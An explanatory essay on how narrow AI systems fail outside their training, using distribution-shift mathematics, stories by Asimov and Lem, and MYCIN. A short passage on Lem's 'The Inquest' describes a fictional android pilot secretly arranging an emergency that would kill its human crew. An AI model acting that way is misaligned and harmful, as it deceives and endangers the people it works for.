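# How narrow AI systems fail outside their training in safety-critical work: cases from fiction and engineering

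## What brittle competence is

In engineering and artificial intelligence, brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when a system meets inputs or uses outside those it was built or trained for. The term became established in AI with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied a specialist's written rules, and it is now also used for image classifiers, driverless cars and language models. Brittleness matters most in safety-critical tasks, where an error can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. A brittle system may do its usual job better than any person, which is often why it was given the job, and its wrong outputs can look exactly like its right ones.

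Sudden failure is part of the definition of brittleness. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. *Brittle System Analysis* extends the comparison with glass and steel. It defines hardness as the level of performance within a system's tolerances, ductility as the level outside them, and brittleness as hardness divided by ductility. By this measure, engineers make a system more brittle when they improve its performance on its usual cases without changing its performance outside them.

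A narrow system has knowledge of only one task or field and cannot draw on knowledge from outside it. A chess program will keep computing moves in a burning building because it has no representation of fire. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead calls a system narrow if a human has to alter it, by retraining it or rewriting its prompts, whenever its circumstances change. By that definition, most large language models are narrow too. The definition is useful for measuring maintenance work, but it conflates how much a system knows with who repairs it. A system with wide knowledge can still be brittle. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes language models that answer one prompt correctly and a nearly identical one wrongly, with the same confidence.

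The training distribution is the mix of situations a system learned from or was designed for, including how often each occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the situations. A driving program that learned from ten million clear roads and three overturned lorries has seen both, but has had little chance to learn about the lorries. Hand-written rules also have a training distribution in this sense, made up of the cases their writers had in mind. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the mix of situations the system meets in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, test and working data all come from the same source, with no such shift. The field calls this the closed-world assumption.

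### New tasks and new stakes

A system can end up outside its training when the task changes, either because new kinds of input arrive or because the right answer to an old input changes. It can also end up there when the task stays the same but the stakes change. For example, a dictation program might occasionally write "fifty" for "fifteen". On a shopping list, the mistake means someone buys too many eggs. When a nurse uses the program to record a dose in milligrams, the same mistake can kill a patient, even though the voices, vocabulary and error rate may be unchanged. The program doesn't represent this difference, because its makers trained it to get words right and counted every wrong word the same.

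An alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help here because the inputs are familiar, so someone has to notice that the use has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of a credit-decision pipeline and an internal search assistant that run on the same model. It proposes a separate "failure budget" for each use, in which failures carry weights from 0.5 for low severity to 3 for critical. A critical failure therefore counts six times as much as a low-severity one, which may be enough for search results but is far too little for drug doses.

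### Four kinds of shift

Kriuk sorts changes of task into four kinds. Write x for the input and y for the right answer.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that connects them to the answers stays the same. For example, a doorbell camera trained on daytime pictures to recognise people has to work at night. The contrast and brightness of the images are new, but what counts as a person has not changed.

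Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, without a change in the kinds of input that go with each answer. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever and cough, as do 20% of patients without flu. If 40% of a clinic's patients have flu in January, a patient with those symptoms has about a 73% chance of having it. If 2% have flu in July, the chance is about 8%. The rule "fever and cough, therefore flu" is sensible in January but nearly useless in July, even though flu causes the same symptoms in both months.

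Concept drift changes the rule itself. If a town lowers the limit on a street from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, a speed-warning app that learned the old limit now gives the wrong answer for an identical picture. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift from gradual drift, in which old and new rules coexist for a time, from incremental drift, in which the rule changes a little at every step, and from recurrent drift, in which an old rule returns, as with a limit that applies only in term time.

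In adversarial shift, someone deliberately changes the inputs to get past the system. Senders of junk mail misspell the words that a filter looks for, and when the filter is updated to catch those misspellings, they switch to new ones. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what will come next, because senders use whatever currently gets through.

Covariate shift and concept drift need different repairs. After covariate shift, the old training examples are still correct, but the system needs more examples of the new inputs. After concept drift, some of the old examples are wrong and must be removed. Real changes usually involve both, though. Hodge and colleagues list a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK as a case of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. But the car must also now keep to the left instead of the right, which is concept drift.

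### Shortcuts, long tails and stated limits

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the system is meant to learn. A pupil who notices that the longest option on old multiple-choice papers is usually correct can score well without knowing the subject, until a different teacher sets the paper. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace many failures of deep learning to shortcut rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions. If developers collect the test set in the same way as the training set, both contain the same shortcut, and testing will not expose it.

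The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If a car can meet 5,000 unusual situations, each on one trip in 100,000, about one trip in twenty includes one of them. Nobody can gather good examples of all 5,000, and Hodge and colleagues point out that some examples are too expensive or too dangerous to collect at all.

The makers of an automated system can limit what they promise by stating its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which they intend it to work. But the system can still fail on unfamiliar input within those conditions. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the model may also never learn a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though that sign is within the domain.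 It can also miss a sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score.

When an automated system reaches its limits, its fallback is to stop, take a safe default action or hand over to a person. For this to work, a detection method has to register that the system has reached its limits. The default also has to be safe for that particular system, since stopping is safe for a lift but not for an aircraft in flight.

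### Expected loss in the test and in use

Let P be the mix of cases in training and testing, and Q the mix in use. Give each case z a loss L(z), the cost of what the system does on that case. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of these costs, weighted by how often each case turns up:

R_P = Σ P(z) × L(z)  and  R_Q = Σ Q(z) × L(z)

A test estimates R_P. The people who depend on the system live with R_Q. If every loss lies between 0 and C, then

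|R_Q − R_P| ≤ C × TV(P, Q)

Here TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no case in common. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) calls the underlying inequality a standard property, and the proof here follows *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020). The gap R_Q − R_P is the sum of (Q(z) − P(z)) × L(z). Subtracting C/2 from every loss leaves that sum unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and the losses now lie between −C/2 and C/2. The gap is therefore at most C/2 times the sum of |Q(z) − P(z)|. That sum is twice TV, so the gap is at most C × TV.

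The bound is an upper limit, so a shift may do no harm or even bring easier cases. But *A Mathematical Theory of Learning* (2014) shows that some loss function always attains the bound, and Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, shows that even a small shift can do damage. Moving a fraction η of the mix onto any case where the system fails changes the distribution by a total variation distance of at most η, and the system then fails on at least η of its cases.

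In an invented example, a system errs on 1% of ordinary cases and 60% of rare ones. Rare cases make up 0.1% of the test set and 5% of use. An error causes a loss of 1 in an ordinary case and 1,000 in a rare one. The error rate in the test is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 60%, or about 1.06%. In use it is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or 3.95%. The table gives the expected loss per case, first with every error counted as a loss of 1 (which is the error rate) and then with the actual losses.

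| | Every error costs 1 | A rare error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Test mix, 0.1% rare | 0.0106 | 0.61 |
| Mix in use, 5% rare | 0.0395 | 30.0 |

Changing only the mix of cases (down the left column) raises the loss almost fourfold. Changing only the stakes (across the top row) raises it about 58-fold. Changing both, from the top left corner to the bottom right, raises it about 2,800-fold, although the system is the same throughout. Someone who weighted the errors correctly but assumed the same mix of cases as in the test would have expected a loss of 0.61 per case, when the actual loss was 30.

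If the cases within each group stay the same, the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.049, so the bound allows a rise of up to 49. The actual rise is 29.4. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives an exact identity that fits this example. In a world that switches between calm and crisis, the gap equals the change in the share of crisis cases multiplied by the difference between the loss in crisis and the loss in calm. Here the gap is 0.049 × (600 − 0.01). Developers can shrink it by making the test mix resemble the mix in use or by making the system nearly as good on rare cases as on common ones.

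The first is hard because it requires a forecast. Poudel tested the theory on 25 years of global stock indices. When the calculation used the actual proportion of crisis periods that followed, the predicted penalty tracked the real gap well, with a rank correlation of 0.729. When it used estimates from the training period alone, there was no significant correlation. Stock prices are very different from hospitals and roads, but the same difficulty applies, because past data can show what a crisis looks like without showing how many will follow.

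### Why a good average says so little

With the numbers above, a test of 10,000 cases contains about ten rare ones. The system gets about six of those wrong, along with about a hundred ordinary cases. The rare cases account for about 6% of the errors but 98% of the loss. Ten cases are also too few to measure the failure rate on rare cases precisely. Six failures in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

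A rival system errs on only 0.5% of ordinary cases but on every rare one. It does better on the test, with an error of 0.60% against 1.06%, but in use it costs 50 per case against 30. *MMLA* (2026) states the general rule that a lead smaller than 2 × C × TV(P, Q) can reverse when the mix changes. For error rates in this example, that means any lead under 9.8 percentage points. A bigger test set drawn from the same mix does not prevent this. The paper adds that if nothing ties the score to the real cost, the score cannot be used to tell which of two options is better.

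*BoardSafety* (2026) shows this pattern in actual tests. It asked six language models to judge whether operations were safe for particular electronics development boards. Gemma-3-12B scored 69.13% overall but recognised only 8 of the 41 cases (19.5%) in which the description left out something needed for a judgment. That was the best result of the six on these cases, and the worst was zero. Mistakes here are serious because an answer of "insufficient information" sends an engineer back to the manual.

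In medicine, the problem often starts with broad labels such as "lung cancer", which covers tumours that look quite different on a scan. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Scores for each subset would show these differences, but leaderboards rarely report them, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). A model's average score also depends on what the test-makers included. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that pruning lopsided benchmarks to even out their subject areas changed models' accuracy significantly, while accuracy on balanced benchmarks stayed about the same.

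Gans offers a reason why users may run into more failures than an evaluator would expect. A bridge might have spans that alternate between 2 metres, which are safe, and 8 metres, which sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is dangerous, an evaluator who averages the spans would rate the bridge safe, even though the walker spends most of the crossing on dangerous spans. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The model is theoretical and has no measurements to support it, but it explains how average scores can rise for years while users keep reporting strange failures.

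### The comparison with people

People are brittle too. Geirhos and colleagues point to related findings in comparative psychology and education, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. Majumdar argues that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of surroundings and cultures. Someone who has driven well in Seville for thirty years may drive badly on their first icy morning in Oslo. A machine that fails on unfamiliar cases may therefore still be worth using, depending on how it compares with whoever would otherwise do the task. Gans calls this alternative the user's "outside option". In his model, the system is worth using only if the expected cost of its errors is smaller than the difference in value between a correct answer and the outside option. That option may be a specialist or, in a district with no radiologist, leaving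 the X-ray unread.

Suppose a person doing the task in the worked example errs on 3% of ordinary cases and 10% of rare ones. On the test mix, this person makes nearly three times as many errors as the system. In use, the average loss per case is about 5 for the person and 30 for the system. If the person instead errs on 80% of the rare cases, their average loss rises to about 40, and the system is the better choice. The two break even when the person errs on close to 60% of rare cases, and the person's error rate on ordinary cases barely affects that figure. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on how well people handle the rare cases, which is hard to measure because people seldom encounter them either.

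## Two early stories: Asimov's "Runaround" and Lem's "Ananke"

Science fiction described brittle machines well before engineers had many real ones to investigate. In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), two men are stranded on Mercury with a robot that is perfectly suited to the planet but cannot finish a simple errand. Stanisław Lem's "Ananke", published in Polish in 1971, is about a huge new spaceship that crashes while its computer is landing it on Mars. The two stories give quite different causes, each in enough detail for a reader to check whether it would produce the accident. Because the accidents are invented, they can't show how often real machines fail, or even that they fail in this way.

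### The robot that circled

In Asimov's "Runaround", set in 2015, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan are on Mercury to report on whether to reopen an abandoned mining station on the sunlit side. The photocell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing. To repair them the men need a kilogram of selenium, which lies in pools on the surface, but their suits withstand direct sunlight for only twenty minutes. So Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back. Donovan has tracked its radio signal for two of those hours, and his map shows it circling the pool. When the men ride out to meet it, Speedy staggers, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

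Powell works out the cause from the Three Laws of Robotics. According to *Runaround*, an exhibition note from Vanderbilt University Libraries, this story was the first publication to state them. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov's engineers designed the robot's brain so that each law sets up a "potential", a push or pull whose strength varies with circumstances, and a higher law prevails only while its potential is larger. Self-protection can therefore override an order, although the laws as worded always rank orders higher.

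Two ordinary decisions brought the potentials close together. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law in this model. And Donovan, who thought the trip was routine, had told it where to find some selenium and added "Go get it", which created only a weak pull. These decisions mattered only because the pool was dangerous. Powell deduces that volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide seeps from the ground nearby, and in Mercury's heat carbon monoxide attacks iron, the robot's main material.

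The danger is slight far from the pool, so the order outweighs self-protection and Speedy advances. Close to the pool, self-protection outweighs the order and Speedy retreats. The two balance somewhere in between, which determines how far Speedy is from the pool but not which side it is on, so the robot can circle the pool indefinitely without either law stopping it.

The trap arises only under specific conditions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the push away from the pool is strongest at the pool and falls steadily to zero four miles away, while the pull of the order is the same everywhere.

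| Self-protection | Casual order (pull of 6) | Urgent order (pull of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (push of up to 5) | Reaches the pool | Reaches the pool |
| Strengthened (push of up to 8) | Circles one mile out | Reaches the pool |

One mile out, the strengthened push is three quarters of 8, or exactly 6. At half a mile it is 7, so Speedy backs off. At two miles it is 4, so Speedy comes forward again. Someone who tested casual orders only on older robots and gave the new model only urgent orders would never see the failure.

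The men's lives depend on the errand from the start, but nothing in Speedy's brain reflects this. The strength of the Second Law's pull depends on how emphatically a person gives the order. People usually give important orders more emphatically, so emphasis is a workable substitute for importance, but a speaker who hasn't thought about the consequences won't supply it. The dictation program that takes down a drug dose also has nothing in it that reflects the stakes. Speedy's failure to return will kill two people, which should bring in the First Law, but Asimov gives no sign that anyone told Speedy about the photocells, and the harm is days away and out of its sight.

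The breakdown also keeps a firm new order from increasing the pull, as it normally would. Powell reckons that half the pathways in Speedy's brain are out of order at the balance point, and Speedy treats shouted commands as part of a game. Donovan proposes increasing the push instead. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so the men have two old robots, left behind by an earlier expedition, throw jars of it behind Speedy. Speedy bounds towards the men, then drifts back as the gas disperses. With the numbers above, raising the maximum push from 8 to 12 moves the balance point from one mile to two, and when the push falls back to 8 the robot returns to its old circle. Powell concludes that they have to get "outside both rules".

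Powell walks into the sunlight, too far to get back alone. He pleads with Speedy, who at first only takes one step forward, stops and recites another verse. The old robot that carried Powell out reaches him first. Its makers forbade it to walk without a rider, and Powell orders it to stay away, but it keeps coming because a human being is in danger. Then, with Powell close to collapse, Speedy seizes him and runs for the shade. The First Law potential is so much larger than the other two that it removes the balance point. The exhibition note from Vanderbilt University Libraries describes the loop as a conflict between preserving human life and self-preservation, but in the story the conflict is between obedience and self-preservation, and the threat to human life ends the loop.

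Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and it is back in 42 minutes. The new pool may have had no gas, so this doesn't prove that a stronger order would have worked in the first place.

Near the end, Powell mentions in passing that Speedy still has to go through its field tests, which reflects worse on the robot's makers and the men. The expedition had brought only one modern robot, and the men depended on it for their lives before anyone had tested it on Mercury.

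### The computer that checked too much

"Ananke" is the last of Lem's ten stories about Pirx, a level-headed space pilot who often ends up investigating things. The ship, the *Ariel*, is so big that its size alone seems to keep it safe. As Domanskii (2020) points out in *How many years to Mars*, Lem compares this confidence to that of the *Titanic*'s passengers a hundred years earlier, which would date the *Ariel*'s crash to about 2012.

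Pirx, by now a commander, witnesses the crash and sits on the committee that investigates it. Culture.pl's guide to the stories, *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, traces the crash to Cornelius, a retired commander who trained the ship's software and under whom Pirx had once served. Cornelius was a perfectionist who tormented his subordinates over trivial details, and he had to stop flying when his obsessive-compulsive personality came to light. The Polish name for his condition comes from the story's title, the Greek word for necessity. His thoroughness made him seem a good choice for training computers. The *Ariel*'s computer learned to check as compulsively as he did, and at the critical moment of the landing, the tasks he had trained it to perform exceeded its capacity many times over. Pirx sends Cornelius the message "Thou art the man", the title of a detective story by Edgar Allan Poe, and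 Cornelius accepts responsibility and kills himself.

Compulsive checking is hard to catch in training because it looks like care. Examiners usually record whether a computer reached the right answer. Extra checks seldom make an answer wrong and occasionally catch a mistake, so a computer that checks everything five times will score as well as one that checks once, or slightly better. The extra checks take time, but the delay is hard to notice when an exercise has time to spare.

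Suppose a computer can make 1,000 checks a second. Cruising requires 100 checks a second and landing requires 300, but the trainer has taught the computer to make every check five times. Cruising now takes 500 checks a second, half the computer's capacity, and landing takes 1,500. During landing, the backlog grows by 500 checks every second, so after ten seconds a new instrument reading has to wait five seconds for the computer to reach it, and the ship has moved by then. Without the repetition, landing would have used 30% of the computer's capacity.

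The overload also comes when the stakes are highest. During a landing, the ship is close to the ground and has to act quickly, so readings change fastest and the load is heaviest.

Any other ship with a computer that Cornelius trained would have the same weakness, however well built the rest of the ship was. If three ships each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing on landing, all three would crash about once in a million sets of landings. But if they share a flaw that landing brings out, the first crash is strong evidence that the next ship will crash too. A second computer to check the first would not help if Cornelius had trained both, because both would fall behind at the same time.

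Domanskii thinks the cause Pirx finds matters less than the crash itself, which he takes as a rebuke to people who believe they have mastered space. He adds that people calm down once they find the immediate cause of a disaster, and then carry on as before. That is a fair warning about inquiries in general, but it undervalues what Pirx finds. People could use the finding that Cornelius trained the computer to decide which ships to keep from landing, which they could not do with a finding of human overconfidence.

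### How a trainer's habits get into a machine

Lem had used a version of this idea before. In *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx*, Oramus (2016) looks at four other stories in the cycle and finds robots "tainted" with humanity because their creators unwillingly made them in their own image. In "Terminus", a simple repair robot is the only survivor of a spaceship disaster. Years later, as it patches leaks, the rhythm of its hands repeats the Morse messages the dying crew hammered on the pipes. It still seems able to mend leaks, so an inspector who looked only at the repairs would not notice anything wrong.

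According to Oramus, the critic Jerzy Jarzębski argues that contamination with humanness finally destroys Lem's robots. One of them falls to its death while trying to prove itself as a mountaineer. The crash of the *Ariel* fits this pattern, but the mechanism is more exact. The trait comes from one identifiable man through his training sessions, and it does its damage under a particular load. The computer doesn't need to be human in any interesting sense, because a machine can copy Cornelius's checks without having anything like his anxiety.

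Another of Jarzębski's examples may be explainable without human traits. In "The Inquest", an android pilot called Calder arranges an emergency that would kill the humans aboard and show that only androids can save the ship. The scheme depends on Pirx giving orders at the decisive moment. Pirx doesn't know what to say, so he says nothing, and Calder has to improvise, which it does badly until it is destroyed. Jarzębski points to Calder's pride and contempt, which may explain why it made the plan, but the plan failed because Calder had not prepared for Pirx to stay silent.

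### Finding the fault beforehand

Speedy's makers could have listed every setting they had chosen and tested the settings together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten settings with two levels each give 1,024, before anyone varies the surroundings. Engineers can run fewer trials by testing every pair of conditions together at least once, but Speedy's failure requires three conditions: a strengthened Third Law, a casual order and a danger near the goal. Four trials can cover every pair of those conditions without ever combining all three.

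The *Ariel*'s computer may have no setting to vary. A computer can learn to check everything five times from a trainer who works that way, even if no specification calls for it. To find the habit, an examiner would have to look at how the computer spends its time as well as at its results, or run a practice landing with every instrument reporting at full speed. Both are easy to think of once someone suspects the trainer, but until then people are unlikely to worry about a computer that checks a great deal.

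The repairs also differ. Once Speedy is working normally again, Donovan can guard against another runaround by giving firmer orders. Rewording a command would not fix Cornelius's computers. Someone else would have to retrain them, and they could pick up that person's habits too.

### What the authors foresaw and missed

Asimov was right that a machine with several aims can settle into a compromise that serves none of them. Speedy neither fetches the selenium nor gets away from the gas, and the gas has it limping by the time the men return with the acid. Asimov also saw that a small difference in wording can matter far more than the speaker expects. Rephrasing a question to a language model can have the same effect.

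Powell's diagnosis is much too easy, though. He can solve the problem by thinking it through because he knows all three rules and remembers that the makers strengthened the one on self-protection. People could still read the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. The behaviour of a modern neural network depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and it has no separate rule for self-protection that an engineer could look up.

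Asimov also makes the First Law easier to apply than it would be in reality. The old robot needs time to answer whether it knows what a mile is, yet it recognises without trouble that Powell is a human being in danger. In a real machine, that recognition is a skill that can fail on unfamiliar input, such as a man in a bulky cork-and-plastic suit on a glittering plain on Mercury. A rule that protects people works only if the machine can tell when a person needs protecting. Donovan himself doubts whether the law will work on a robot in Speedy's condition, and Powell answers that they have to take the chance.

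Lem's account is closer to present practice. Developers now train many systems on examples and human judgments, and the systems can pick up things that nobody meant to teach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a related problem in which systems learn shortcuts from patterns in the training material, whereas the *Ariel*'s fault began with the teacher. Critics have treated the story mostly as literature. The Kirkus review of the 1982 English collection, *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, calls its two long stories, one of which is "Ananke", pedantic. *Two Faces of Mars* traces the story's pessimism to a short period of doubt about crewed spaceflight and to early findings from the Mariner probes. That may explain the gloomy setting, but the training fault doesn't depend on it.

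Lem did not anticipate how many people would train a system. Large numbers of people write the text that a language model learns from, and others rate its answers, so an unwanted habit may not be traceable to any one person. Pirx identifies Cornelius as the source because he once served under him and knows what he was like. Jarzębski, quoted by Oramus, attributes Pirx's successes to chance and an extraordinary intuition, and says that he "is not a systematic thinker". An inquiry can't count on having a member who happens to know the person responsible.

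Pirx's message also blames one man, though others chose a grounded officer to train the computer and approved it to land a ship without first testing it under a workload as heavy as a landing's.

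## MYCIN and the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

In the early 1970s a team at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, which became one of the best-known expert systems. It advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, and in a blinded test on meningitis it matched specialists. When a user described a case of cholera, though, its advice would have left the patient to die. Critics could argue in detail about what was missing because MYCIN's builders had put its medical knowledge into explicit rules, unlike the habits that the *Ariel*'s computer learned from Cornelius, which nobody had written down.

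### How the rules worked

The team first planned a program that would check doctors' prescriptions and warn about unsuitable ones. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the builders' book about the project, this would have required linking three Stanford computers. A program that asked the doctor for the facts was quicker to build.

MYCIN kept its medical knowledge separate from the procedure that applied it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, reports that this knowledge consisted of about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. Under one rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and is gram-negative (it does not hold a particular dye), there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

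The program applied such rules by backward chaining, working from the question back to the data. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules for inferring identity and checked their conditions one at a time. If other rules could settle a condition, MYCIN made that condition a new goal; otherwise, it prompted the doctor for the answer. A doctor who wanted to know why MYCIN needed the dye result could type "WHY" and see the *Bacteroides* rule.

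The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* defines as a number from −1 to +1. Suppose the laboratory gives the dye result a certainty of 0.8, while the other two findings are certain. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, by 0.6 to get 0.48. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.4, it adds 40% of the remaining distance to 1, and the total rises to about 0.69.

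For evidence e in favour of a hypothesis h, a certainty factor is roughly

(P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

A finding that raises the probability of an infection from 20% to 68% would have a certainty factor of 0.48 / 0.8, or 0.6. The builders later admitted that their attempt to derive the method from probability theory was flawed. The method treats each piece of evidence as independent, so two rules that rest on the same fact count it twice. Many weak hints can also add up to near certainty, with twenty rules of strength 0.2 giving a total of 0.99. Since a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease, MYCIN disregarded any total of 0.2 or less, such as the 0.19 from two rules of strength 0.1.

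*Major Lessons from This Work* adds that the factors really measured how important it was to act on a conclusion. When MYCIN recommended treating for *Streptococcus*, its number combined the likelihood of that infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. MYCIN therefore partly accounted for the stakes, unlike the dictation program that transcribes a drug dose. But its rules reflected only the dangers the experts had in mind when they wrote each one, and nobody could separate the stakes from the likelihoods afterwards.

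### A blinded test against specialists

An earlier trial on blood infections had gone well, but its judges knew where the advice came from. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blinded trial. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. With the treatment the patients had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then judged whether each one was acceptable, without knowing that a program had written any of them.

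| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford specialists (average of five) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

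MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings, but the best of the five specialists had 50, and that difference is too small to show that the program was better. Although only 65% of MYCIN's ratings were acceptable, this does not mean that a third of its prescriptions were dangerous. The evaluators often disagreed with one another, and in the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had chosen penicillin alone while at least half of the evaluators preferred two drugs. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's own doctors missed no treatable infection, but they did so by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

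All ten patients had meningitis, and a person had already picked out the relevant facts from each chart. The result is good evidence of how MYCIN performed on the cases it was built for. Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical setting, which could have shown how the program performed on patients who had not been selected in advance.

### Two weeks of tetracycline

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described such a case in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salts, sometimes within hours, and the essential treatment is to replace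 them. McCarthy assumed that a physician would know this and look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea.

McCarthy also listed what MYCIN's variables could stand for. These included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. He did not connect the list with the cholera case, but it suggests that the program made the mistake partly because it could not represent the possibility that the patient would die before finishing the course.

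MYCIN also did not predict what a treatment would do. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a section of the same paper, McCarthy pointed out that the rules led directly from facts about the patient to a drug. The doctors who supplied the rules had already considered the drugs' effects, so MYCIN usually did not need to predict them. In cholera, though, the patient keeps losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. McCarthy considered finding a convenient way to represent such simultaneous events a major unsolved problem for AI.

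A programmer could have fixed this case by adding one rule, "if cholera, replace fluids", but MYCIN had other gaps. McCarthy also told it that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a foetus, and *Major Lessons from This Work* records that the program accepted this. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing linked amniotic fluid to pregnancy.

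MYCIN handled some unfamiliar input more safely. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the team had finished the program, and when a user entered a new bacterium of this kind, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but a doctor who saw it would know to look elsewhere. A cholera case was more dangerous because MYCIN's vocabulary included the organism, so the program carried on as usual.

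McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognise their own limitations. The new bacterium illustrates the first problem and cholera the second. McCarthy's (1983) draft of the lecture makes most of the same argument but doesn't use the word "brittle" or include MYCIN's advice on cholera. The published version puts the word in quotation marks, so he may have borrowed it. By 1986, "brittleness" was in the titles of papers by Douglas Lenat and John Holland, who proposed very different solutions.

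### Lenat: too little common knowledge

Lenat, an AI researcher, thought expert systems failed because they had no general knowledge to use when their specialized rules didn't apply. He used the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is told about a rusty old car and concludes that the car has measles. Every rule in the program may be correct for patients, but the program contains nothing about what a car is. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Texas to supply such background knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd set out the plan in a 1986 paper, "CYC: Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks."

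The staff of Cyc wrote down, in a formal language, facts that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them, such as the fact that people stay dead, that a person cannot be in two places at once, and that water runs out of an overturned glass. Lenat expected that after about a decade of this work the system would contain enough knowledge to learn much of the rest by reading.

General facts turned out to conflict. The statement that vampires don't exist, for example, is true of the world but wrong in a discussion of *Dracula*. The project therefore divided its knowledge into "microtheories", each internally consistent and valid in a particular context. This avoided contradictions, but the system had to select the right context for each question.

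On a panel recorded with the 1983 draft, before Cyc began, McCarthy answered a remark by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that human-level AI might take 300 years. McCarthy said that the field first needed conceptual advances, and that entering the data was not the obstacle. The cholera case supports him. A program could contain the facts that people die without water and that tetracycline takes days to work, and still recommend tetracycline alone if it had no good way to reason about both facts together.

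Cyc moved to a company, Cycorp, in 1994, and grew to tens of millions of facts and rules. It had commercial and government uses, and at the Cleveland Clinic it helped medical researchers turn their questions into database searches. It never became the common foundation for other programmers' expert systems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus reviewed research on common sense in 2015 and found no published systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do, so outsiders have had little basis for judging how much it reduced brittleness.

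Lenat was right that specialist rules depend on much ordinary knowledge, but his method of supplying it has done less well. Language models have since absorbed much of this knowledge from text written for other purposes, but whether this makes them less brittle is still disputed. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining such models with Cyc so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

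### Holland: rules that cannot learn

Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, blamed the brittleness of expert systems on the need for people to write and repair every rule by hand. The rules would cover only what those people had foreseen, however much knowledge they contained. In "Escaping Brittleness" (1986), he argued for systems that create new rules and test them through experience.

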